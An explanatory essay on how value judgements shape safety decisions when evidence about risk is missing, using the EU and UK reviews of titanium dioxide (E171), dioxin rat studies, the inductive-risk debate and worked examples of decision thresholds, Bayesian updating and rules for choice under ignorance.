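# How value judgements enter safety policy when evidence about risk is missing

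## What do "value judgement" and "missing evidence" mean in safety policy?

Safety policy is the set of rules by which governments and companies decide which products and technologies people may use, and on what conditions. Each decision requires facts about how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It also requires a value judgement, a judgement about what matters and how much, such as how bad a missed danger is compared with a needless restriction. Officials often have to decide before they have the facts, and scientists, philosophers and regulators have argued for more than fifty years about what settles such cases.

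Titanium dioxide, which appears on European labels as E171, is a white colouring added to cakes, soups and sauces to make them look better. In 2021 a panel at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, finished a review that drew on thousands of studies. The panel could not rule out that particles of the colouring damage DNA, which can lead to cancer. It therefore could not set a safe daily intake, according to EFSA's *Titanium dioxide* (2021). It also had not shown that E171 harms anyone, since the evidence for general toxic effects was inconclusive. An official who receives this finding still has to allow or restrict the colouring, and waiting for better studies means allowing it in the meantime.

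Some of that official's questions are factual, such as whether E171 damages DNA in people who eat it, at what dose, and how many cancers would follow. These have answers, whether or not anybody knows them. Other questions are about what chance of cancer is worth accepting for whiter icing, whether it counts for more that small children eat E171 without having chosen to, and whether the same chance would be acceptable in a medicine, where titanium dioxide is also an ingredient. No experiment can answer these. They depend on risk tolerance, which is how much risk a person, company or society is willing to accept for a given benefit.

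Facts and values are hard to separate because somebody has to choose what to count. Kunreuther and Slovic (1997), in *Science, Values, and Risk*, give the example of coal mining between 1950 and 1970, when accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a good deal while accidental deaths per employee rose slightly. A government that needs a certain amount of coal has reason to count by the ton, and a union leader has reason to count by the worker. Both figures are facts, but choosing which one to show a minister is a value judgement, and a minister who sees only the chosen figure cannot tell that a judgement was made.

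### Risk assessment and risk management

Regulators have traditionally dealt with this mixture by separating risk assessment from risk management. A committee of American scientists, lawyers, and industry and union experts set out the standard version in the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The report defines risk assessment as using the available facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management weighs the policy options and picks one, combining the assessment with engineering data and with social, economic and political concerns.

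The committee divided assessment into four steps. Assessors ask whether a substance causes a given harm, how the probability of harm changes with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and what the overall risk is, including how uncertain the estimate is. EFSA's panel had difficulty with the first step because it could not say whether E171 damages DNA in people. EFSA still limited itself to assessing the risk. When asked whether it was banning the colouring, it said no, because that decision belonged to the European Commission and the member states, which banned it from August 2022.

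This scheme has lasted. In *The History of Risk at EPA*, the US Environmental Protection Agency credits the 1983 report with principles that the agency has built into its practice ever since. But the committee recognised that assessors also have to make policy choices, because at each step they meet gaps in the data and must choose an inference to fill them. It called these choices "risk assessment policy" and recommended that agencies write them down in advance. A guideline might specify, for example, which mathematical curve assessors use to estimate the effects of low doses from experiments at high doses. Such a guideline is a default assumption, meaning a rule for what to assume where data are missing.

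Critics of the agencies had wanted to move risk assessment into a separate organisation, away from political pressure. The National Research Council committee advised against this because assessors and managers needed to talk to each other. It also thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge, which no reorganisation would fix.

### How evidence goes missing

Sometimes evidence is missing because nobody has done the study yet. When EFSA reviewed E171 in 2016, it asked for new research on possible reproductive effects so that it could set an acceptable intake. In response, researchers carried out a long animal study of reproduction and development. Time and money can close gaps like this one, so an official can reasonably ask how long the wait will be.

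Other gaps would stay open at any reasonable level of spending. Alvin Weinberg, an American nuclear physicist, coined the word "trans-science" for questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but that science cannot answer. His main example in *Science and Trans-Science* (1972) is the genetic effect of low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the natural mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about a two-hundredth as much, should raise the rate by half of one per cent. The question mattered for policy because the bodies that set radiation standards had accepted a yearly dose of about that size for the public. Testing directly for the half per cent increase would take about 8 billion mice at the 95 per cent confidence level, and still 195 million at the 60 per cent level.

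So many animals are needed because the number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the effect. Weinberg notes that a dose some thirty times higher would need about 10 million mice, around 800 times fewer. But high-dose results cannot simply replace the missing low-dose ones. He mentions experiments suggesting that at low doses the effect rises with the square of the dose. If that curve is drawn through the same doubling point, the predicted increase at 150 millirems falls from 0.5 per cent to 0.0025 per cent. The choice of curve therefore changes the prediction by a factor of two hundred, and the experiment needed to decide between the curves is too large to run.

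Very rare accidents raise the same difficulty. Engineers of the time combined the failure rates of individual parts to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure at about one in ten million per reactor per year. Testing this estimate directly would mean running, say, a thousand reactors for ten thousand years, during which about one catastrophe would be expected. The calculation might also leave out a type of failure that no one has thought of.

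Weinberg also applied his term more broadly, to the behaviour of individual people and even to the choice of which research to fund. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, replied in the same journal with a letter also titled *Science and Trans-Science*. He wrote that some of these questions are inherently beyond the reach of science, while others are beyond it only at present. This distinction seems right, and it matters for policy because waiting for an answer helps only if science will eventually provide one.

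Evidence can also exist but be unavailable to the regulator, because a manufacturer may have run the test and kept the result. The Committee on Toxicity, which advises Britain's food regulator, records that the reproductive study of E171 came to the regulator from the Titanium Dioxide Manufacturers Association. If an industry withholds such a study, a regulator with no power to demand it might never learn that it exists, and its officials would lack evidence that the company's own toxicologists have.

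Finally, everyone may have the evidence but interpret it differently. Great Britain did not follow the EU ban on titanium dioxide (E171). Food Safety News reported in *UK disagrees with EU position on titanium dioxide* (2022) that the Food Standards Agency had reviewed the evidence and identified no safety concern. A fuller review followed in the Committee on Toxicity's *Statement on the Safety of Titanium dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024). The committee started from 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, the highest dose tested, at which researchers saw no harm. It divided this by ten for differences between species and by ten again for differences between people, to get an acceptable daily intake of 10 milligrams per kilogram. It estimated that children who eat a lot of foods with E171 could take in 1.3 to 2.6 times that amount, but still expected no ill effects because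 real exposures were probably lower and the limit was cautious.

The British and European experts reviewed somewhat different evidence, since three years separated the reviews and the British committee relied mainly on studies of the food-grade material. The Europeans could not exclude damage to DNA, while the British advisers found little evidence to suggest it. But both statements could be true of a single set of studies. They differ in the burden of proof, the rule about which side loses if the evidence does not settle the question.

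More studies do not always supply the missing evidence. In *Keep it complex* (2010), Stirling looked at 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies, a mature field in which individual reports often give tiny margins of error or none. The results differed by many orders of magnitude, so a government could have used them to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Energy policy had plenty of findings but lacked a shared evidence base, meaning a set of findings about a risk that all parties to a decision can inspect and accept as a basis for argument. Such a base is missing when findings are kept secret or when the parties dispute how to interpret them.

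### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

In ordinary speech "risk" covers any danger. Economists and risk researchers often follow the American economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) limits the word to cases where the probabilities of the possible outcomes can be measured. Knight called cases where nobody can measure them "true uncertainty". A passenger on a routine flight faces a risk in this sense, because airlines have long accident records. The official with the E171 file knows which outcome is feared but faces uncertainty, because the studies give no firm basis for estimating its probability.

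Ignorance is a deeper problem because it concerns outcomes that nobody has thought to list. Stirling's example is halogenated hydrocarbons, which seemed inert and harmless until scientists belatedly recognised that they were interfering with the ozone layer. An assessor with perfect data on every known hazard of these chemicals would still have missed their effect on ozone.

The philosopher Dominic Roser doubts that the boundary between risk and uncertainty matters in practice. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises his argument: policymakers almost always have some probability to work with, even if it is only an educated guess, and they should use a poor estimate if it is the best one available. That may well be sound advice, but the estimate is still a guess, and two competent people can guess differently.

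Decisions about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can involve many of these difficulties at once. Developers run capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. The results are often inconclusive, partly because nobody can stage a real attack to check. The developer holds most of the results, and outsiders who see them may disagree about what they imply, but someone still has to decide whether to release the model.

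### The claim and three rivals

In all these cases, missing evidence seems to shift decisions toward values. A cautious official and a bold one will both ban a product if tests clearly show that it kills people, and both will allow it if tests clearly show that it is harmless. Which official is in charge matters only when the evidence falls between these extremes. Weinberg came close to saying this about radiation. He thought the dispute would have been more sensible if scientists had admitted early on that the question went beyond science, and that people could then have taken it up "on moral or aesthetic grounds".

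One reply is that values matter just as much when the evidence is complete. Suppose a government knew every consequence of making a vaccine compulsory. It would still have to judge whether those consequences justify overriding a person's right to refuse treatment. *From epistemology to policy*, a paper on teaching philosophy to science students, uses this example to argue that moral reasoning is part of every practical decision and does not arise from limits in knowledge. The argument establishes that values are always present, but leaves open whether they always affect the outcome to the same degree.

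In *The Use of Science in Policy-Making* (1998), a study of research on dioxins (a group of toxic chemicals), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas argued that the assessors' half of the traditional division of labour is not free of values either. Studies of exposed people, laboratory animals and biochemistry could all be read in more than one way, so scientists had to judge which mistake would be worse to make. Philosophers discuss this problem as inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Because Douglas's argument starts from the uncertainty of the studies, it also gives some support to the idea that values play a larger part in the science when the evidence is weak.

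On another rival view, the evidence does leave a gap, but something other than values fills it. Two officials with identical values may still decide differently because they began with different priors, the probabilities they gave to a hypothesis before seeing new evidence. An official may simply apply the agency's default assumption, as the British committee did when it divided by a hundred. Or the side with more political power may win. Weinberg himself described the American fight over a supersonic airliner as a contest between people who could summon votes and grant favours. But a default may itself reflect a value judgement made years earlier, when a committee wrote the rule. Choosing to divide by a hundred rather than by ten means deciding to err on the side of caution.

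The last possibility is that the causation runs the other way, and people lack agreed evidence because their values already conflict. People who distrust an industry will also distrust its studies, and each side can keep commissioning its own. Kunreuther and Slovic wrote that answering risk controversies with more science "is likely to exacerbate conflict", since technical analysis cannot reduce distrust or disagreement about values. They based this judgement on research into how the public perceives risk, but did not test it directly. Good new studies should bring cautious and bold people closer together if missing evidence is what lets values in, but give them more to argue about if the conflict of values comes first.

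## Why can evidence alone not settle whether something is safe enough?

Better studies can reduce the doubt about whether a product is dangerous, but they rarely remove it, so somebody has to say how much doubt is acceptable. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this is a moral decision and that scientists cannot avoid making it. The usual arguments for that conclusion did not impress him. People had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study, and that they are human beings with prejudices. But choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and prejudice is a fault that good scientists try to correct. Rudner wanted to show that values enter even when a scientist does everything right. His argument runs as follows:

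1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it must be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

In Rudner's examples, someone who certifies that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should be very sure, because a mistake could kill people, while an inspector who passes a batch of belt buckles can be less sure. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously asked that question.

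The argument concerns how scientists ought to reason. Rudner left it to psychologists and sociologists to find out how they actually do.

### The decision threshold

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), in which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey disputed Rudner's conclusion, gives a rule that can make step 4 exact. Under this rule, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

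Suppose an official must either restrict a product or allow it, and that the probability that it is dangerous is p. Restricting a harmless product is a false alarm, which costs F. Allowing a dangerous one is a missed danger, which costs M. Correct decisions cost nothing extra. If the official restricts the product, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because restricting is a mistake only if the product is harmless. If the official allows it, the expected cost is p × M. Restricting is therefore better when

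p × M > (1 − p) × F

Adding p × F to both sides gives p × (F + M) > F, and so

p > F / (F + M)

The fraction on the right is the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which a decision-maker would restrict rather than allow. It depends only on how bad a missed danger is relative to a false alarm. Someone who counts a missed danger as 19 times as bad should restrict at any probability above 1/20, or 5 per cent. The threshold rises to 1/5, or 20 per cent, if a missed danger is 4 times as bad, and to 50 per cent if the two mistakes are equally bad.

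Imagine two officials who agree that a food colouring has a 10 per cent chance of causing cancer. The official with the 5 per cent threshold bans it and the official with the 20 per cent threshold allows it, although they have no factual disagreement at all. (If the chance had been 1 per cent or 60 per cent, they would have made the same decision.)

Jeffrey's own example was a man deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. The man thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, so he puts the chance of breaking at 20 per cent. If getting wet is exactly as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, his threshold is 50 per cent and he should skate. If getting wet is more than four times as bad as that, perhaps because the water is deep, his threshold falls below 20 per cent and he should stay on the shore, even though the chance of the ice breaking is the same.

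The formula simplifies by putting every consequence on a single scale, so somebody has to decide how many lost jobs equal one case of cancer. It also assumes that the official wants to minimise expected harm. The statistician Abraham Wald had proposed a different rule, minimax, for cases where nobody knows the probabilities. Under minimax, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With only these two options, an official who follows it restricts the product whenever M is larger than F, however unlikely the danger is. Jeffrey thought this far too pessimistic as a general policy, though he accepted that extreme caution is sometimes wise and admitted that nobody had worked out when. So choosing a rule also involves a judgement about how cautious to be.

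### Borderline tumours in the dioxin studies

Rudner had discussed only the last step of an investigation, when a scientist accepts or rejects a conclusion. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists can make mistakes with serious consequences well before that. She took the term "inductive risk" from the philosopher Carl Hempel, who had pointed out that a rule for accepting hypotheses can lead scientists to accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one. Nobody can say whether the rule is good without deciding how bad each error is. Douglas found that scientists can make the same two errors when they choose a method, describe the data and interpret the results.

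Her main example is a cancer study that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978, which became central to the limits regulators set for dioxins. The researchers gave rats one of three daily doses for two years, with about fifty female rats at each dose. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers at least three times, first for the original study, then in 1980 at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency, and again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The counts differed each time, although the slides were the same. The seven pathologists who examined the slides in 1990 had a new classification system meant to make such judgements clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the difficult slides by majority vote.

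A pathologist who calls every borderline growth non-cancerous will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and regulators may set the limit too high, which would make more people ill. Calling every borderline growth cancerous has the opposite effect, and industry pays for unnecessary controls. These consequences were easy to foresee. After the 1990 reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

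Douglas supports blinding where it works, but hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists could not work fully here. The two higher doses had visibly poisoned the livers, so an experienced pathologist could recognise those slides, and most of the borderline growths were on them. If the borderline growths had been spread evenly across the groups, a pathologist's habit of leaning one way would largely have cancelled out when the groups were compared.

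The choice of a statistical test raised the same problem at an earlier stage. The dioxin studies used a 5 per cent significance level, so a dose with no effect would still test positive about one time in twenty. (This differs from a 5 per cent decision threshold, which applies to the probability of danger given the results.) A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Using more animals reduces both errors, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

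Scientists then disagreed about how to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more liver tumours than untreated rats. Some scientists took this as a sign of a safe threshold, a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. Their reading was supported by the fact that eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose also showed signs of poisoning, so the cancer might have been a by-product of damage that only larger doses cause. Others replied that a study with fifty rats per group cannot detect a one per cent rise in cancer, which would be serious in a population of millions. Douglas considers both readings plausible. Countries that assumed a threshold set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States.

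Douglas's argument also starts from different premises than Rudner's. Brown and Stegenga set it out as a formal deduction in *The Validity of the Argument from Inductive Risk*, following a reconstruction by the philosopher Joyce Havstad. Scientists have the same moral responsibilities as everyone else, so they ought to consider the foreseeable consequences of their mistakes. When those consequences include illness or economic loss, considering them means judging how bad they are. Values therefore have a legitimate place within the science in such cases. Unlike Rudner's argument, this one does not assume that scientists declare hypotheses true or false, which was the premise critics attacked first.

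Douglas's conclusion is also narrower than Rudner's. She excludes research whose errors would affect nobody outside the field, and gives work on beams of atoms as an example. She also thinks the consequences of a mistake hardly matter when a scientist has almost no chance of being wrong.

### Leaving the values to policymakers

She argued against the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in judging what the evidence shows. Its defenders accept that values influence which questions scientists study, and that ethics rules out some experiments, such as those on people who have not consented. They also allow scientists to prefer simple or consistent theories, because they think these preferences help find the truth.

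The value free ideal has a political purpose. Betz (2013) argues in *In defence of the value free ideal* that a democracy should let its elected institutions choose collective goals, and that experts who build their own moral views into their findings take away part of that choice. According to *Du Bois’ democratic defence of the value free ideal* (2017), the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois defended the ideal partly because he thought science would otherwise lose public trust.

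Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. In his example, a sample from a batch of polio vaccine has passed a test. Whether the batch is safe enough depends on who will receive it, and a probability of safety that justifies injecting pet monkeys may be too low for children. The hypothesis "this vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify a use, so a scientist who simply accepts it cannot serve both the doctor and the vet. If the scientist reports the probability instead, each can apply their own threshold. In terms of the formula, scientists supply p and decision-makers supply F and M.

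Jeffrey saw two problems with this proposal. It required a satisfactory theory of how evidence gives a hypothesis a probability, and he did not think one existed. It also seemed unlike ordinary science, since physics textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without assigning them probabilities.

Betz avoids part of this difficulty by not requiring scientists to give a single number. They can instead give a range, say that an outcome is possible, or say what would follow from a certain assumption. In the dioxin case, they could report a range of tumour counts, use both models of low doses, and show how the results change with the significance level. Betz bases this approach on guidelines for authors at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. The guidelines distinguish six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a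 full set of probabilities, and recommend a kind of statement for each. Betz argues that scientists can always weaken a statement until it is about as certain as the fact that coal burns or that plutonium is toxic. At that point, the chance of error and the inductive risk are both too small to matter in practice.

MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, adds that Rudner and Douglas have an outdated picture of regulation. Regulators once asked simply whether a substance was safe or unsafe. The Delaney Clause, an American law, treated any food additive as unsafe if it caused cancer in people or animals. It became unworkable when chemists discovered how many foods contained carcinogens and how much these differed in strength. Regulators now mostly want to know how large a risk is and how each available policy would affect it. A government worried about floods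 can build levees, move people away or improve its evacuation plans. Overestimating the risk would have different consequences for each option, so assessors cannot adjust their estimate to suit them all. MacGillivray recommends that they keep the estimate neutral, test how far it depends on their assumptions, and pass it on to a formal analysis that makes the values explicit.

I think the strongest point in this reply is the practical one that an official cannot tell how much caution assessors have already built into an estimate, and so may add the same caution again.

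### Whether a probability can be neutral

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. MacGillivray adds that the probability itself can incorporate doubts about its value. An assessor who thinks two models equally credible, one giving a 10 per cent chance of harm and the other 40 per cent, can report 25 per cent.

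The arithmetic is right, but the assessor first had to decide which models to include. Suppose a third model puts the chance at 1 per cent. If the assessor gives all three equal weight, the answer drops to 17 per cent, and an official with a 20 per cent threshold now allows a product she would have banned. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, make this kind of objection to MacGillivray. Formal methods still require people to choose which models to use, how many, and which data to count as evidence.

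Betz would presumably tell the assessor to report the whole range, from 1 to 40 per cent. That is honest, but it does little to help an official whose threshold is 20 per cent. Brown, in *For Values in Science*, describes this as a trade-off between certainty and informativeness. Scientists can nearly always make a statement more certain by making it vaguer, and they must decide when it is too vague to be useful. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, likewise concludes that advisers cannot avoid value judgements when communicating results to policymakers.

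The titanium dioxide reviews give some support to both sides. The European panel's statement that it could not exclude DNA damage is the kind Betz recommends, and it was informative enough to lead to a ban. The British committee's statement was also cautious, but it pointed the other way. Scientists who make only statements that are almost certainly true still have to choose which ones to put in the summary.

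Douglas went further in her book *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). In a passage that Betz quotes, she wrote that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". This seems too strong, since people can ignore the possibility that coal does not burn without making a moral judgment. Her point is more convincing in the dioxin case, where the choice between two plausible models changed the legal limit a hundredfold.

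Some critics reject the argument at an earlier point. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, accept that scientists can always be wrong but deny that social values must therefore decide how much evidence is enough. They argue that a field can set its standards for scientific reasons, and that bringing in social values would make agreement harder because people disagree about those values too. The philosopher Isaac Levi had earlier separated deciding what to believe from deciding how to act and held that only the second requires value judgements, according to the summary in Henschen (2021), *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*. This is plausible for research with no immediate use, but it helps less with a pathologist who reads slides for a regulator. She can follow a fixed convention for borderline growths without ever thinking about public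 health, but the convention will still produce more of one kind of error than the other.

MacGillivray points out that agencies' default assumptions leave individual scientists less freedom than Douglas supposes, but he accepts that these assumptions shift the moral question to the institutions that write them. Hicks and colleagues agree that institutions should do more to settle that question. They answer the worry about democracy by arguing that the values guiding an assessment can come from elected officials, public consultation, or a law that requires an agency to protect health, rather than from the scientist.

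Philosophers still disagree about the value-free ideal. Brown reports a near consensus against it among specialists, while Sikorski lists a number of recent papers that are more favourable to it, including Menon and Stegenga's *Sisyphean science* (2023). Brown and Stegenga jointly wrote that Douglas's argument is sound but that they disagree about what follows from it. Stegenga still defends a version of the ideal that he thinks the argument does not affect.

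Much of the argument applies to safety policy whichever camp is right. Both accept that evidence alone cannot determine whether to restrict a product, because no study of the product can supply F and M. Under Jeffrey's proposal, scientists would no longer make the largest value judgement, whether something is safe enough, but they would still make smaller ones when choosing methods and wording their findings. These smaller judgements matter little when every reasonable method gives about the same answer. When the answers differ widely, publishing all of them, as could have been done with the three readings of the rat livers, at least lets an official see how much depends on the choice of method.

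### Standards of proof and wishful thinking

Douglas argues that values can legitimately affect how scientists handle evidence, but only in an indirect role, where scientists use them to judge how much evidence is enough, given the consequences of a mistake. In a direct role, a value is itself a reason for the conclusion. She allows a direct role in decisions such as whether an experiment is ethical, but not in deciding what is true, because wanting a claim to be true does not make it true. A company's toxicologists would therefore not be justified in finding its products safe because they want them to be.

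A pathologist examining slides from rats exposed to dioxin might count a tumour only when the signs of cancer are clear, because she thinks needless regulation does great harm. She is then setting a standard of proof. Her count still depends on what is on the slides, and a reader who knows her standard can allow for it. If she leaves out obvious tumours for the same reason, she is putting her values in place of the evidence, even though whether dioxin causes cancer in rats does not depend on what anyone prefers. Her count then reflects what she wanted, and people who want something else cannot use it.

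This explains why even people who reject the value-free ideal condemn the second practice. IAI's *Bias in science can and must be exposed* gives the example of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet biologist who promoted a theory of heredity because it seemed to fit communist values, and whose farming policies killed millions of people. Setting a standard of proof according to how harmful a mistake would be is far less controversial. Defenders of the value-free ideal want officials to do this, and object only when scientists do it for them.

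The distinction is harder to apply at the extremes, and Uygun Tunç and Tunç doubt that it holds at all. An official who counts a missed danger as 999,999 times as bad as a false alarm will ban a chemical if the probability that it is dangerous exceeds one in a million. A study of fifty rats per group could hardly ever bring the probability below that threshold, so the official will ban the chemical whatever such a study finds. The threshold is still formally a standard of proof, but the study has no influence on the decision. Others could discover this by asking the official beforehand which result would change the decision and whether anyone could afford a study that might produce it.

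## Do values decide more when the evidence is weaker?

Three officials have to decide whether to restrict a product. They all put the chance that it is dangerous at 10 per cent, but they disagree about how bad it would be to allow a dangerous product compared with restricting a safe one. Ana, who most fears missing a danger, would restrict the product if the chance were above 5 per cent. Ben's threshold is 20 per cent, and Carl's is 50 per cent because he thinks the two mistakes are equally bad. If they had to decide today, Ana would restrict the product and the other two would allow it.

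Suppose they first order a weak test, which raises an alarm for two-thirds of dangerous products but also for one-third of harmless ones. Out of 300 products like this one, 30 would be dangerous and 270 harmless. The test would raise an alarm for 20 of the dangerous products and 90 of the harmless ones, so a product that sets it off has a 20 in 110 chance of being dangerous, or 18.2 per cent. It would raise no alarm for the other 10 dangerous and 180 harmless products, so a product that does not set it off has a 10 in 190 chance, or 5.3 per cent. Neither result would change anyone's decision. Ana would restrict the product either way, since even 5.3 per cent is above her threshold, and Ben and Carl would allow it either way.

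Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same figures more quickly. It is simplest with odds:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that the product is dangerous divided by the chance that it is harmless, so a probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9. A test result multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how often the result occurs with dangerous products divided by how often it occurs with harmless ones. An alarm from the weak test occurs twice as often with dangerous products, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/(2 + 9), or 18.2 per cent. A result without an alarm occurs half as often with dangerous products, so it halves the odds to 1 to 18, or 5.3 per cent.

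A strong test might raise an alarm for 200 of every 201 dangerous products and only 1 of every 201 harmless ones. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 200, raising the probability to 95.7 per cent. Without an alarm, the odds fall to 1 to 1,800, or 0.06 per cent. All three officials now restrict the product after an alarm and allow it otherwise. They still disagree about how much each mistake matters, but this no longer affects their decisions.

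Values gradually matter less as tests improve. Carl would restrict only if an alarm multiplied the odds by more than 9. Ana would allow only if a reassuring result divided them by more than 2.1, which the weak test only just failed to do. An alarm that tripled the odds would raise the probability to 25 per cent, at which point Ana and Ben would restrict but Carl would still allow.

Repeating the weak test also helps, but slowly. Eight alarms in a row would multiply the odds by 256. But even if the product is dangerous, a third of the results would be reassuring on average, and each of these would cancel an alarm. The officials would need about 24 tests to end up eight alarms ahead. Even that assumes the tests' errors are independent, which they may not be if every laboratory uses the same strain of rat.

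The example also depends on two features that real cases may lack. The first is that all three thresholds lie between 0.06 and 95.7 per cent. An official with a threshold of 0.01 per cent, which might be reasonable for something that could kill millions of people, would restrict the product even after the strong test cleared it.

The other feature is that the product either is or is not dangerous, so good evidence pushes the probability towards zero or one. For some risks, the probability stays in between however good the evidence is. If surgeons know from thousands of operations that one patient in ten suffers a certain complication, further records will only confirm the 10 per cent. Ana, Ben and Carl could then disagree for ever about whether the operation is worth it, despite excellent evidence. Values decide the outcome whenever the probability stays between people's thresholds, and weak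 evidence is one common reason it does.

### Disagreement about the starting point

The three officials began with the same prior. Two other officials share a threshold of 20 per cent, but the sceptic starts from a 1 per cent chance of danger and the worrier from 40 per cent. After an alarm from the weak test, the sceptic's probability is 2 per cent and the worrier's is 57 per cent. After a reassuring result, they are 0.5 and 25 per cent. Either way, the worrier restricts the product and the sceptic allows it, although they agree on how bad each mistake would be.

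With the strong test, the sceptic and the worrier make the same decision whatever the result, though they still disagree about the exact probability. An alarm raises the sceptic's estimate to 67 per cent and the worrier's to 99 per cent, so both restrict. A reassuring result leaves both estimates far below 1 per cent, so neither restricts.

So when evidence is weak, decisions depend largely on prior beliefs as well as values, and an outsider may be unable to tell which of them explains a decision. The sceptic will restrict the product only if a test multiplies the odds of danger by about 25 or more. An official with a 10 per cent prior and a threshold of 73 per cent would need the same result. They would make the same decision after any test of this product, though the sceptic thinks danger is unlikely and the official minds it less. A minister who sees only their recommendations might accuse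 both of not caring about safety.

The probability an adviser reports may reflect what he believed beforehand more than the weight of the evidence, as Magnus (2018) points out in *Science, Values, and the Priority of Evidence*. It would help if advisers also reported the likelihood ratio, since people with different priors can each apply it to their own. When the ratio is close to 1, everyone can see that the test has settled very little.

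Disagreements over thresholds can be larger or smaller than disagreements over priors. In odds, thresholds of 5 and 50 per cent differ by a factor of 19, while priors of 1 and 40 per cent differ by a factor of 66. A regulator with records of hundreds of similar products can considerably narrow the range of sensible priors, but there may be no such records for a new kind of product.

### Choosing without probabilities

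Sometimes nobody can offer a probability worth using. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives an example from the philosopher Jon Elster in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). A political scientist would probably estimate the chance that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000 if pressed, but it would be odd to act on the number. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, denied that such cases exist, arguing that people's choices imply probabilities even when they don't state any. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and mysterious noises, but this would not show that the dogs knew the odds.

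Decision theorists have proposed several rules for these cases. A hypothetical company can release a product, release it with safeguards, or hold it back. The first two columns of figures in the table give the value of each outcome compared with holding the product back.

| Option | If dangerous | If harmless | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | −20 | +20 | 20 |
| Release with safeguards | −8 | +12 | 8 |
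| Hold | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Under maximin, which is Wald's minimax rule restated for gains instead of losses, a company chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes here are −20, −8 and 0, so the company holds the product. Under maximax, the company compares only the best outcomes, which are +20, +12 and 0, and releases the product without safeguards.

Minimax regret instead picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best result the company could have had in the same circumstances. If the product turns out to be dangerous, the best choice was to hold it, so releasing it without safeguards has a regret of 20 and releasing it with safeguards has a regret of 8. If it turns out to be harmless, the best choice was to release it without safeguards, so holding it has a regret of 20 and releasing it with safeguards again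 has a regret of 8. The company therefore releases the product with safeguards, because the maximum regret is 8, compared with 20 for each of the other options.

Each rule suits a different attitude. The Open University's *Challenges in advanced management accounting* explains that maximin is roughly the choice of someone averse to risk and maximax the choice of someone who seeks it. Minimax regret suits people who would regret a large missed opportunity as much as a large accident. The three rules lead to three different decisions from the same payoffs, and the company cannot use facts about the product to decide which rule to use. This is the clearest case for the claim that values determine the decision when evidence is missing.

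People between the extremes can use the optimism-pessimism rule, which Gray sets out in *Rules for Choice Under Ignorance*. The company chooses a number α between 0 and 1 for how optimistic it is. It multiplies each option's best outcome by α and its worst by 1 − α, and adds the two. Releasing then scores 40α − 20, safeguards score 20α − 8, and holding scores 0. The company should hold if α is below 0.4, use safeguards if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and release if it is above 0.6.

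The company would get the same answers by treating α as the probability that the product is harmless and maximising expected value. A pessimist with an α of 0.3 therefore makes the same choices as someone who believes the product is 70 per cent likely to be dangerous. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two attitudes that could explain such a choice. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding as if the unknown probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk avoidance, or giving more attention to worse outcomes. Ambiguity aversion resembles a pessimistic prior belief and risk avoidance resembles a value, so removing the probabilities does not make it easier to tell beliefs from values.

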